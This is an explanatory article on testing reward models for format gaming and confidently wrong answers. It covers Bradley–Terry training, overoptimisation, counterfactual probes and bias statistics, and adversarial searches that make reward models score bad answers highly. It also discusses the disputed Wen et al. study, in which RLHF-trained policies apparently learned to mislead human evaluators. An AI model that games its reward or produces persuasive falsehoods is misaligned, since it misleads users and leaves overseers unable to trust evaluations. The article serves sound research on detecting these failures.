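# Testing reward models for format gaming and confidently wrong answers

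## What a reward model is and what counts as a blind spot

A reward model is a machine learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score meant to predict how much people would like the answer. Developers build reward models because human judgement is slow and expensive, and training a chatbot requires far more judgements than people could give. Developers use the scores to train a language model or to select among its answers, and that language model is called the policy.

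A reward model stands in for human judgement, but it can give high scores to kinds of answer that people would rate lower or that are factually wrong. These are its blind spots, and they do more damage than ordinary mistakes because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well. Researchers look for them with probes, inputs designed to reveal a blind spot. Much of this work concerns answers that score well because of their length and layout, and answers that are fluent and confident but false.

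### From preference pairs to a score

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt with the better one marked. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another says it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advises checking a current source. The rater chose the Ramaphosa answer, which was correct but also longer and more cautious, and the label does not record which of these qualities led to the choice. The reward model has to infer the reason from many such pairs and can get it wrong.

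The usual way to turn pairs into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

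The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A and B have the same reward, the predicted preference for A is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 2, the predicted preference is 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or about 88%, which is odds of roughly 7 to 1. If it is higher by 4, the predicted preference is about 98%.

To fit the reward model, developers minimise the average of the following loss over all their pairs, where y_w is the winning answer and y_l the losing one:

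loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

A reward model that scores the winner 2 points above the loser has a loss of 0.13 on that pair. The loss is 0.69 for a tie and 2.13 if the winner scores 2 points below the loser, so training adjusts the model most on the pairs it gets badly wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

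*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes a dataset of about 33,000 prompts. Labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a separate experiment, reward models predicted the choices of labellers in their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of labellers outside it 69.6% of the time. Disagreement like this makes the accuracy of reward models hard to interpret in general. If people disagree about a quarter of the pairs, a reward model that misses a quarter may be doing about as well as possible, and its overall accuracy does not show whether the misses are scattered disagreements or one consistent blind spot.

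Only score differences within one prompt carry meaning. Suppose that one reward model gives two answers 7 and 5, and another gives the same answers −3 and −5. The gap is 2 in both cases, so the predicted preference and the loss are identical. Any quantity f(x) that depends only on the prompt can be added to the scores, because it cancels in the subtraction. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows that such a shift also doesn't change the optimal policy under the standard training objective. A score of 6 for a recipe and 2 for a proof therefore does not mean that the recipe is better. Researchers fix the zero point by convention. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton shifted each reward model so that the initial policy's answers, before any optimisation against the scores, averaged zero. Someone testing a reward model therefore learns little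 from one answer's raw score without the score of another answer to the same prompt.

Bradley–Terry also simplifies human preferences. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it assumes, among other things, that preferences are transitive, that a single number captures them, and that it doesn't matter who the annotator is, but real preferences often violate these assumptions. If half the raters want brevity and half want thoroughness, the fitted score describes a compromise that may suit neither group.

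### Kinds of reward model

Most of the above assumes a scalar reward model. To build one, developers take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs one number. *RRC* (2026) describes this layer as a linear projection, which means the score is a weighted sum of the features, typically several thousand, in the network's final internal representation. Any feature that correlated with winning in the training pairs can acquire a positive weight, even if it had nothing to do with why the answer won. The model outputs only the score, without reasons that a developer could inspect.

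Generative reward models produce their verdict as text. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) divides them into models whose score comes from the probability of a particular output word and models that write a critique. The simplest version is an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to say which answer is better, which needs no special training. According to the same survey, generative models cope better than scalar ones with out-of-distribution answers, meaning answers unlike the training data. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also finds that scalar models in particular struggle when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes. But some generative models grade against a list of criteria, and if the list omits an important requirement, the verdict can mislead even when the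 critique is fluent.

Both designs can score a whole answer or part of one. A process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) writes the score at step t as r_t = σ(f(x, s_1:t)), a number between 0 and 1 computed from the problem x and everything written up to that step. The meaning of this number depends on the training labels. Some developers label a step by whether it is correct, and others by how likely it is to lead to the right final answer, so a valid step that leads to a dead end gets a high label under the first method and a low one under the second.

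### Why optimisation finds errors that a test set misses

Developers use the scores in three main ways. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting policy. In best-of-n, a program samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the policy unchanged. In data selection, developers keep high-scoring answers for later training. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, adds editing prompts to raise a score, and shows with a small worked example that a scoring defect can favour different behaviour under different optimisation methods.

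All of these search for the highest-scoring answers, while a random test set does not. Suppose one answer in a thousand is bad but has an oddity that makes it score above all others. A test set of 500 preference pairs holds 1,000 answers, so on average it contains one of these. That lowers ranking accuracy (the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the better answer higher) by 0.2 percentage points, which is too little to notice. But if we draw 1,000 answers to a single prompt and keep the top scorer, the chance that at least one has the oddity is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, and whenever that happens, a bad answer is selected. Even with 16 draws the chance is 1.6%, sixteen times the base rate. Reinforcement learning can raise it further, since each update makes the odd answer more common in the next round.

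*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) listed reward models' vulnerability to adversarial inputs as a possible problem. It noted that an agent acting in an environment could not give the reward model arbitrary inputs, because it would first have to bring about the corresponding observations. This limit mostly does not apply to language models, because the policy writes the answer that the reward model reads.

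Reward hacking is the general name for a policy raising its reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, and called a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They showed that, across all possible stochastic policies, two genuinely different reward functions can meet that condition only if one of them is constant. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the regime in which further gains in the proxy strictly reduce the true reward.

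Random noise alone would not produce that fall. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then picking high-scoring answers selects for both in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of the gain in score is a gain in true quality. True quality still rises, but more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues, who used one large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller ones on its labels, found that true quality rose and then fell. They concluded that either the noise breaks these assumptions or there is some other kind of error. A natural candidate is error that grows as answers become less like the training data, since optimisation moves the policy towards such answers.

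Making a reward model more accurate helps, but less than one would hope. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low worst-case regret, where regret is how far a policy falls short of the best one available. They also prove that for any fixed test error, optimisation can still produce a policy with large regret under some realistic data distributions, and that similar problems persist when developers penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point.

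### Format gaming and confidently wrong answers

A blind spot is a kind of answer that a reward model misjudges, rather than a single scoring error. Researchers identify one by comparing the model's scores with a reference, such as human judgements, a known correct answer or another model, so what counts as a blind spot depends on the reference. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes the best-known kind of reward error, in which a bad answer scores higher than the best answer available. It adds that a bad answer with a middling score can also do harm, because the policy may stall near it on the way to a better one.

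Format gaming means gaining reward through length, layout or expected phrasing without better content. Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. One answer is "About ten minutes, then cool it in cold water." Another gives the same advice in four bullet points, with a heading, a bold line about the importance of timing and a closing offer of further help. If the reward model scores the second answer higher, the extra reward comes from its presentation, because the advice is the same.

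A confidently wrong answer is fluent and assured, but false. A policy asked which planet has the shortest day might reply, "Mercury. Because it lies closest to the Sun, it rotates fastest, and a full day lasts only nine hours." The correct answer is Jupiter, at about ten hours, and Mercury turns very slowly. The false reply gives a reason and a number, and a reader who does not know the subject has no way to spot the error. A reward model that scores it above "Jupiter, I think" has a blind spot. This is more dangerous than a blind spot for format gaming because the user comes away misinformed.

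### Two origins of a blind spot

Either failure can begin with the raters or with the training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives an example of each. In the first, a simulated robot trained on human feedback to grab a ball learned to place its claw between the camera and the ball, which fooled the raters into approving it as a grasp. In the second, language models produced text that the reward model scored very highly but human raters thought was bad, so only the reward model was wrong.

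Examples of raters favouring certain formats are easy to find. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), which describes how developers trained the ChatGLM assistant, reports that people tend to prefer longer, well-structured answers, and that this leads the reward model to over-emphasise such features and overlook content. The preference came from people and training exaggerated it, which suggests that the two origins often mix. There is less evidence that raters favour confident errors. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) names annotators' lack of specialist knowledge as a source of unreliable feedback. Such annotators plausibly reward confidence when they cannot check the facts, but the survey does not measure how often they do.

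Other patterns do not come from raters' preferences. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) found that leading reward models gave high scores to answers with no punctuation and to answers with random text in the middle. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) noticed that every correct solution in the mathematics part of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, put its final answer in a typeset box, while every incorrect one put it under a heading. When they swapped the two formats, which has no bearing on whether a solution is correct, ranking accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%.

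The right test depends on whether raters share the reward model's error. If they do, asking similar raters again will only confirm the model's score, so the researcher needs a known correct answer, an expert, or a comparison that changes only the suspect attribute and keeps the content fixed. If no rater would endorse the pattern, almost any careful reader can judge the answers, and the hard part is finding answers that show the pattern among the vast number a policy could write.

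The right repair also depends on whether raters share the reward model's preference. If raters favor long answers, collecting more pairs from them would strengthen the model's preference for length. Developers have to change the instructions, bring in people who can check the facts, or adjust the data, as the ChatGLM team did by sorting it into buckets to balance length. If no rater holds the preference, developers can add the bad answers to the training pairs as losers. Bukharin and colleagues did this without any new human labels, using an ordinary answer as the winner in each pair. This is safe only because nobody would dispute the label. If developers do the same with tidy bulleted answers that many raters would have chosen, they overrule those raters. They may have good reason to do so, but they are then deciding what the reward model ought to measure.

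*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei and colleagues, observed that a learning system in effect has an adversarial relationship with its reward function, which usually stays fixed while the system looks for ways around it. The paper proposed making the reward function an agent too, one that would search for situations that the system rated high in reward but a human would rate low. It added that this agent would have to be, in a somewhat subtle sense, more powerful than the system it checks. Bukharin and colleagues credit the proposal but point out that the 2016 paper did not implement it and that having people supply the labels would be expensive and difficult. Their own search replaces the human with a second reward model and looks for answers that the reward model being tested scores high and the second model scores low.

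## How a probe is built and scored

A probe starts with prompts and, for each prompt, at least two answers whose difference the researcher understands. A reference judgement determines which answer is better. The researcher then compares the reward model's scores with that judgement and checks whether the mismatch is larger than chance would produce. Mistakes can enter at each step, and some make a sound reward model look biased.

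### Choosing the prompts

The prompts limit which blind spots a probe can reveal, because a reward model may favour a feature only in answers to some kinds of question. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) reports this in Skywork-V2-8B, an open-weight reward model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. Over 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets, the model favoured only bold text among the seven formatting features tested. Over 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. A researcher using only the broad prompts would have missed the preference for lists, while the how-to requests alone might have led them to think the model favoured lists in every kind of answer.

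For their main search, Wang and colleagues wrote 20 topic descriptions by hand, such as "User asks for a how-to guide for a common everyday task". One language model then generated scenarios within each topic, and another wrote several prompts per scenario. The researchers used this method because they found it hard to extract coherent, non-toxic topics from public chat logs. They acknowledge that the generated prompts may not resemble what real users ask.

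### One-sided and two-sided edits

To isolate an attribute, researchers build counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, only in that attribute. Comparing existing answers is a poor way to do this because other attributes may vary too. If the longer answers in a dataset are also better researched, a reward model that rewards only research will seem to reward length.

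In a one-sided design, the researcher changes one answer and compares it with the original. For example, the researcher might put a heading above the reply "About ten minutes, then cool it in cold water" to the question about boiling an egg. The heading does not improve the advice, so the reward should not rise. If the edit inserts an error instead, the reward should fall. These predictions depend on the claim that the edit does not improve the answer, which people can dispute (a heading may well help in a long answer). A one-sided probe therefore needs a reference judgement about the edit.

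A two-sided design avoids this. The researcher takes a preference pair with a known winner and changes both answers, and sometimes the prompt as well. Wu and colleagues built reWordBench mainly in this way. One of their edits puts ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and of both answers. Another puts spaces around every punctuation mark. They reasoned that quotation marks keep the meaning but arguably worsen the style, so a lower score could be justified. Since the edit affects both answers equally, though, the winner should still win:

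1[r(x, y_w) > r(x, y_l)] = 1[r(x′, y_w′) > r(x′, y_l′)]

The primes mark the edited texts, and 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

However, a two-sided edit can hide a bonus that both answers receive. Suppose a reward model adds 2 points to any answer with a heading. Putting a heading on both answers raises both scores by 2, so their order stays the same and the probe detects nothing. A policy trained on the scores could still gain 2 points every time it wrote a heading. A one-sided edit would expose the bonus. Some of Wu and colleagues' edits avoid this problem by changing the two answers differently. One adds the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the wrong one. Comments do not affect what a program does, so the correct program should still score higher, but a reward model that responds to the words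 will get the order wrong.

The usual measure for two-sided edits is the ranking accuracy drop:

ranking accuracy drop = ranking accuracy before the edit − ranking accuracy after it

Wu and colleagues compute the drop in accuracy only over pairs that the edit can apply to, so a change to Python code is not scored on a question about history. The accuracy of a reward model they trained in the standard way fell from 93.6% to 78.3% on ordinary chat pairs, a drop of 15.3 percentage points. This is a net figure, so if 12 pairs in 100 went from right to wrong and 8 went from wrong to right, the drop would be only 4 points, even though the reward model's ranking changed on 20 pairs.

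### Bias strength and the judge's win rate

For one-sided edits the size of the change in reward is informative, and Wang and colleagues average it. They define a reward model's bias strength towards an attribute A as

R(A) = E[r(x, y with A) − r(x, y without A)]

where E means the average over all prompts x and all counterfactual pairs for each prompt. To find out whether the attribute makes answers better or worse, they show the same pairs to an LLM judge and compute its win rate:

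J(A) = E[J(x, y with A, y without A)]

Here J(x, ·, ·) is 1 if the judge prefers the version with A, 0 if it prefers the version without, and 0.5 for a tie. They call A a bias if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5, meaning the reward model scores the version with A higher on average but the judge tends to prefer the version without it.

Suppose we add a closing offer of further help to four answers, and their rewards change by +1.2, +0.4, −0.3 and +0.7. The average change is R(A) = +0.5. If the judge prefers the edited answer in one of the four pairs, J(A) = 0.25. The edit raises the average reward even though the judge usually doesn't prefer it, which is the pattern of a bias, but four pairs are too few to establish one.

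Now suppose the changes are +6, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The mean is +1.125, more than twice as large as before, but the reward model prefers the edited answer in only one of the four pairs. If the judge also prefers the edited answer only in that pair, the two agree on every pair. But R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is 0.25, so the attribute still counts as a bias under the definition. This can happen because R(A) depends on the size of each change, while J(A) depends only on how many pairs the edited answer wins.

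Which figure matters more depends on how developers will use the scores. If they are labelling preference pairs, the reward model's win rate of 25% matters more. In reinforcement learning, the +6 may matter more, because the policy can learn which prompts produce that jump and make the edit only on those. It seems best to report both figures and to read the pair behind any extreme value.

### When a single answer counts as a successful attack

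Averages suit a probe that asks about one named attribute. A search for individual bad answers needs a rule for deciding whether each attempt worked, and Bukharin and colleagues use two. Their standard criterion asks for a pair of answers that the tested reward model r and the gold reward model r_gold rank in opposite orders:

r(x, y₁) > r(x, y₂) and r_gold(x, y₁) < r_gold(x, y₂)

Two nearly identical answers can satisfy this by luck, since small errors in either score are enough to reverse the order. The strict criterion therefore looks at how good or bad the attacking answer is compared with ordinary ones:

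z(r(x, y₁)) > 0 and z(r_gold(x, y₁)) < −1.96

The z-score is how many standard deviations a score is above or below the average for the starting policy's answers. An attacking answer must get an above-average reward while its gold reward is more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. If the starting policy's answers have a mean gold reward of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, the attacking answer's gold reward must be below 2.04. Bukharin and colleagues describe this as the bottom 5% of answers, but it is the bottom 2.5% if the scores are normally distributed.

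An older attack that replaces words with synonyms met the standard criterion on 18.8% of Bukharin and colleagues' test prompts and the strict criterion on none. An attack success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which criterion the researchers used. When people or LLM judges were the reference, Bukharin and colleagues applied only the standard criterion, because those judges compared two answers and did not give the scores needed to compute a z-score.

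### Ruling out chance

Wang and colleagues apply a one-sided t-test to each half of their definition. For the reward model, the test gives the probability of a mean change at least this far above zero, relative to the spread, if the true mean were zero. For the first four changes in the example above, that probability is about 10%. For the judge, a coin-toss calculation is enough. A judge with no preference would choose the edited answer in at most one of four pairs with probability 5/16, or about 31%.

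Adding pairs helps the reward model's half of the test more than the judge's. If the mean and spread stayed the same over 16 pairs, the probability for the reward model would fall to about 0.3%. A judge with no preference would still choose the edited answer four times or fewer in 16 about 4% of the time. The judge's half may need more pairs because a verdict without scores carries less information than a difference in scores.

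Testing many attributes raises the risk of false alarms. Among 17 attributes with no real effect, the chance that at least one passes a 5% test is about 58%, if the tests are independent. Wang and colleagues guard against this with the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of attributes tested. They also use separate prompts for the search, the filtering and the final test, because chance usually inflates the top score in a search.

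Their final test also requires the effect to appear with at least two of the three language models that wrote the edited answers. They order the three probabilities from smallest to largest, double the middle one, multiply by 17 and require the result to be below 0.01. With probabilities of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.4, the result is 2 × 0.0002 × 17 = 0.0068, so the attribute passes even though one of the language models showed no clear effect. Passing doesn't show that the effect is large, because with enough pairs, even a reward difference too small to matter in training would pass.

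### When the rewriter changes more than the attribute

A statistical test can't fix a probe whose pairs also differ in some untested way that affects the score. For example, a language model asked to make a film review more positive may also correct the spelling. If the reward model gives lower scores to text with typos, the score rises and the researcher attributes the rise to the positive tone. Collecting more pairs makes this confounded estimate more precise but doesn't correct it.

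Wang and colleagues tried to prevent unintended changes in the rewrites. They told the rewriters to make minimal edits and leave existing mistakes alone, and they steered their search away from attributes that would require large changes. They also used three rewriters from different companies, so that a quirk of one would show up as a disagreement with the others.

They then checked the results with GPT-5-mini. Depending on the attribute, it found the requested feature in 77% to nearly 100% of rewritten answers. It also gave the vast majority of pairs 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing nothing else. These checks are reassuring, but GPT-5-mini was one of the three rewriters, so it was partly grading its own rewrites. Using several rewriters also does not correct for a habit they all share.

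Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose a remedy for shared habits, which is to rewrite every answer twice. The quantity they want is the average treatment effect, a term from causal inference:

ATE = E[r(x, Y(1)) − r(x, Y(0))]

Y(1) and Y(0) are the same answer with and without the attribute, and identical in every other respect. With perfect counterfactual pairs, R(A) would measure exactly this. Let Re(y, 1) be a rewrite of y that has the attribute and Re(y, 0) a rewrite that lacks it. Reber and colleagues compare three ways of estimating the effect:

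| Estimate | If the original y has the attribute | If the original y lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Average reward of all such answers, minus the average in the next column | Average reward of all such answers |
| Single rewrite | r(x, y) − r(x, Re(y, 0)) | r(x, Re(y, 1)) − r(x, y) |
| Double rewrite | r(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(x, Re(y, 0)) | r(x, Re(y, 1)) − r(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) |

For the two rewriting methods, the estimate is the average of these differences over the whole dataset. The double rewrite compares two rewritten texts and never uses the original's score. The rewriter corrects typos in both texts, so the effect of the correction cancels.

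To test this, Reber and colleagues needed an attribute whose true effect they knew. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect a reward model's score, and added typos only to the reviews that did. One review with typos in 30% of its words scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate for this review is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which would suggest that starting with a vowel sharply lowers the score. The double-rewrite estimate is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, which is correct. Across the dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero as they added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

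This problem is relevant to Wang and colleagues' results because they used the single-rewrite design. Most of their sampled answers already lacked the attribute, so they saved money by using the original as the version without it. Each pair therefore compared a rewritten answer with an untouched one. Their instruction to leave mistakes alone should reduce the problem, but a second rewrite would have been a stronger safeguard. It is also inexpensive, since Reber and colleagues paid roughly $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

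Reber and colleagues prove that rewriting twice gives an unbiased estimate if two assumptions hold. The first is that the rewriter's unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. If a rewriter adds bold text whenever it turns prose into a list, and removes it whenever it turns a list back into prose, only the list version has bold text, and the estimate for lists includes the effect of the bold. The second is that the unwanted changes and the attribute affect the reward separately, so their effects add up. This would fail if, say, a reward model penalized typos more heavily in formal answers than in casual ones. Reber and colleagues do not claim that these assumptions always hold.

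On several of the top models from RewardBench, the naive method gave much larger estimates than the double rewrite for the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller estimates for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias towards length may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluations. One model they tested had been designed to correct several supposed biases of another, including length. They estimated that it had improved less than the naive method indicated.

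They also warn that adding an attribute to answers that lack it can have a different effect from removing it from answers that have it. The effect of adding it is probably more useful for predicting what a policy will learn to add.

### Comparing the reference judgements

Even a well-built pair is useless if the reference judgement is wrong. The most dependable reference is a known correct answer, as in mathematics or a quiz. But such answers exist only for questions that someone can check, and they are no help in deciding whether a bulleted list suits a recipe better than a paragraph.

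A gold reward model can score any number of answers, and it supplies the numerical scores that the strict criterion requires. Its scores count as correct only because the experimenters decided to treat them that way. Bukharin and colleagues used Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model in their simulated experiments. This is the same model that rewarded random text in the middle of answers when they attacked it elsewhere in the paper. The simulation is still informative because the gold model also labelled the training data for the tested reward models. But an answer that both models wrongly scored highly would not have counted as a successful attack.

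An LLM judge is more flexible, and Wang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5. They expected the choice of judge not to matter much, as long as it was capable and broadly shared human values, and they printed sample pairs for readers to check. Some cases are less clear than others, such as one of the 17 candidates, advice to consult a mental health professional if a conspiracy theory is causing distress. The advice looks out of place after a question about whether Tupac is alive, but reasonable people could disagree about whether it makes other answers worse.

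LLM judges can also be swayed by which answer comes first, so Bukharin and colleagues showed their judges every pair in both orders and counted a preference only if the same answer won both times. They caution that adversarial answers may fool an LLM judge as well as a reward model, and their human and LLM judges differed widely over attacks on one of the models. If the judge shares a reward model's blind spot, J(A) rises above 0.5 and the attribute no longer counts as a bias under Wang and colleagues' definition.

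The remaining option is to have people judge the answers. Bukharin and colleagues had four annotators compare 50 samples for each attack method. The annotators weren't told which method had produced an answer, and they could rate two answers as similar in quality. This is enough to catch gibberish, but checking a confidently wrong answer takes knowledge and time.

### How people judge persuasive wrong answers

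*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence on this point. It tests whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a policy is trained on a reward model's scores, makes the policy's answers more accurate or only makes them seem so. The models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards.

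For the first task, Wen and colleagues used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments). The policy had to choose between a correct answer and a plausible distractor, and argue for its choice. Several annotators working without a time limit had already established the correct answer. Wen and colleagues trained one policy with a reward model built for this task, and another with a general reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots.

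The second task was programming, with problems from the APPS collection. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average. There was too little human feedback to train a reward model for this task, so the policy earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests. This imitated the simple checks that human evaluators had used in a pilot study.

Wen and colleagues then recruited 35 people for the reading task and 10 students with Python experience for the programming task. They drew 250 questions from each dataset. The readers could see the passage and had 3 minutes per question, while the programmers had 10 minutes and could run the code. Participants didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training, never saw the same question twice, and earned more money for correct verdicts.

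The training barely improved correctness, but people approved of the outputs more often and made more mistakes:

| Setting | Rise in human approval | Error rate of the evaluators | Wrong outputs accepted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

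For the last column, Wen and colleagues used only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed does not explain the increase. With two possible answers, random guessing gives an error rate of 50%. The readers did not do much better than that before training, and they did worse than that after training with the task-specific reward model.

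Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after the models were trained. A lack of effort does not seem to explain this. The readers used their full 3 minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its wrong programs passed every test that the evaluators thought to write.

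Wen and colleagues concluded that ordinary training can teach a model to mislead people without anyone intending it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later disputed that the training was ordinary. They read the code and found that the reward models for the reading task did not receive the passage, so their scores could not reflect which answer was correct. The policy received only the beginning of the passage, cut off at about 480 tokens. Using GPT-4o, they estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question, so the policy could not learn to answer correctly but could still learn to sound correct.

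A rerun of the reading task used the general reward model and a newer language model, which was allowed to reason before answering. Both models were given the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original study it had stayed around 50%.

This does not show that the missing text was the whole explanation. When Chandna and colleagues went back to the shortened passages but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or the added reasoning must have made some difference too. They did not rerun the task-specific setting or the human study. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but did not test how much this mattered.

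Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They argued that truncation is common in popular training software. They said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long text. They stand by their claim but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended deception. Their paper had mentioned neither the truncation nor the withheld passage, so a reader would have thought the setup was more typical than it was.

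The study is therefore weak evidence about how often standard training produces misleading models. It is better evidence about human judges, because the dispute is about how the outputs became persuasive. In the reading task, the evaluators accepted about two thirds of the trained models' wrong answers even though they had the passage in front of them. So a probe for confidently wrong answers should use questions with known answers, or give its judges far more than three minutes.

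## Probes that change the format and leave the content alone

A one-sided probe for format gaming adds or removes one piece of formatting without changing the content. It shows whether a policy could gain reward by changing the layout of its answers, but not whether the extra reward would be undeserved, because people sometimes have good reasons to prefer a tidier answer.

### Bold text, lists and emojis

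Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, studied seven features of chatbot answers: length, bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative tone, such as an opening "Sure". For each feature except length, they built 200 counterfactual pairs. They took prompts from Chatbot Arena, generated answers with seven small open-weight models, and removed the feature from answers that had it. Then they counted how often each judge preferred the version with the feature, counting a tie as half a win. They expected an unbiased judge to score near 50%.

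| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (LLM judge) | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 80.5% | 87.25% | 88.75% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B (generative) | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% | 77.75% | 75% | 85% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B (compares two answers) | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 64.25% | 84.75% | 47.75% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B (scalar) | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
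| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B (scores several qualities) | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% | 27% | 28.5% |

All five judges strongly favoured bold text. With 200 pairs, a judge with no preference would usually pick the formatted version between about 43% and 57% of the time. ArmoRM's results for lists and emojis fall within that range, so they show no clear preference for or against either.

Some of the figures are far below 50%. FsfairX preferred the version with emojis in only 15% of pairs, which is a strong bias against emojis by Zhang and colleagues' own benchmark. They describe the model as unbiased on emojis and exclamation marks because they were looking for preferences in favour of a feature. Training a policy on these scores would reward it for avoiding emojis.

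A win rate also doesn't measure the size of the reward difference. A scalar reward model almost never gives two different texts exactly the same score, so a model that added 0.01 points for bold text could prefer the bold version as often as one that added 3 points. GPT-4, by contrast, could declare a tie, and did so in 53% of the list pairs. We would also need the bias strength to find out how much a policy could gain from bold text.

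A standard test set would hardly have revealed these preferences. In each of RewardBench's four categories, Zhang and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of pairs had bold text in only one answer. A reward model could therefore add a large bonus for bold text and lose almost no ranking accuracy on RewardBench.

The evidence about people is weaker, because nobody voted on the counterfactual pairs. Zhang and colleagues instead compared the winning and losing answers in almost 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. Bold text appeared in 7.6% of the winners and 4.5% of the losers, and lists appeared in 38.8% and 31.7%, respectively. Winning answers averaged 192 words and losing answers 160. But the answers also differed in many other ways. If stronger chatbots use more bold text, bold will be more common among the winners even if voters don't care about it.

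They did the same with GPT-4's verdicts on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own. Bold text appeared in 42.8% of the winning answers and 16.8% of the losing ones. They concluded that GPT-4 typically has stronger format preferences than people do. The figures for bold text and length fit this, but the gap for exclamation marks was larger in the human votes (18.5% against 15.8%) than in GPT-4's (23.3% against 21.8%). The comparison is rough because the two datasets contain different prompts and answers.

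### How little biased data it takes

To find out how a reward model acquires such a preference, Zhang and colleagues introduced one through the training data. They started from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had scored several answers to each prompt, and kept 71,600 pairs with a clear difference in score. They deleted every example that contained the feature under study, added a small number of counterfactual pairs that always labelled the version with the feature as the winner, and trained a reward model on the result.

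| Biased pairs added | Win rate of bold text | Win rate of lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

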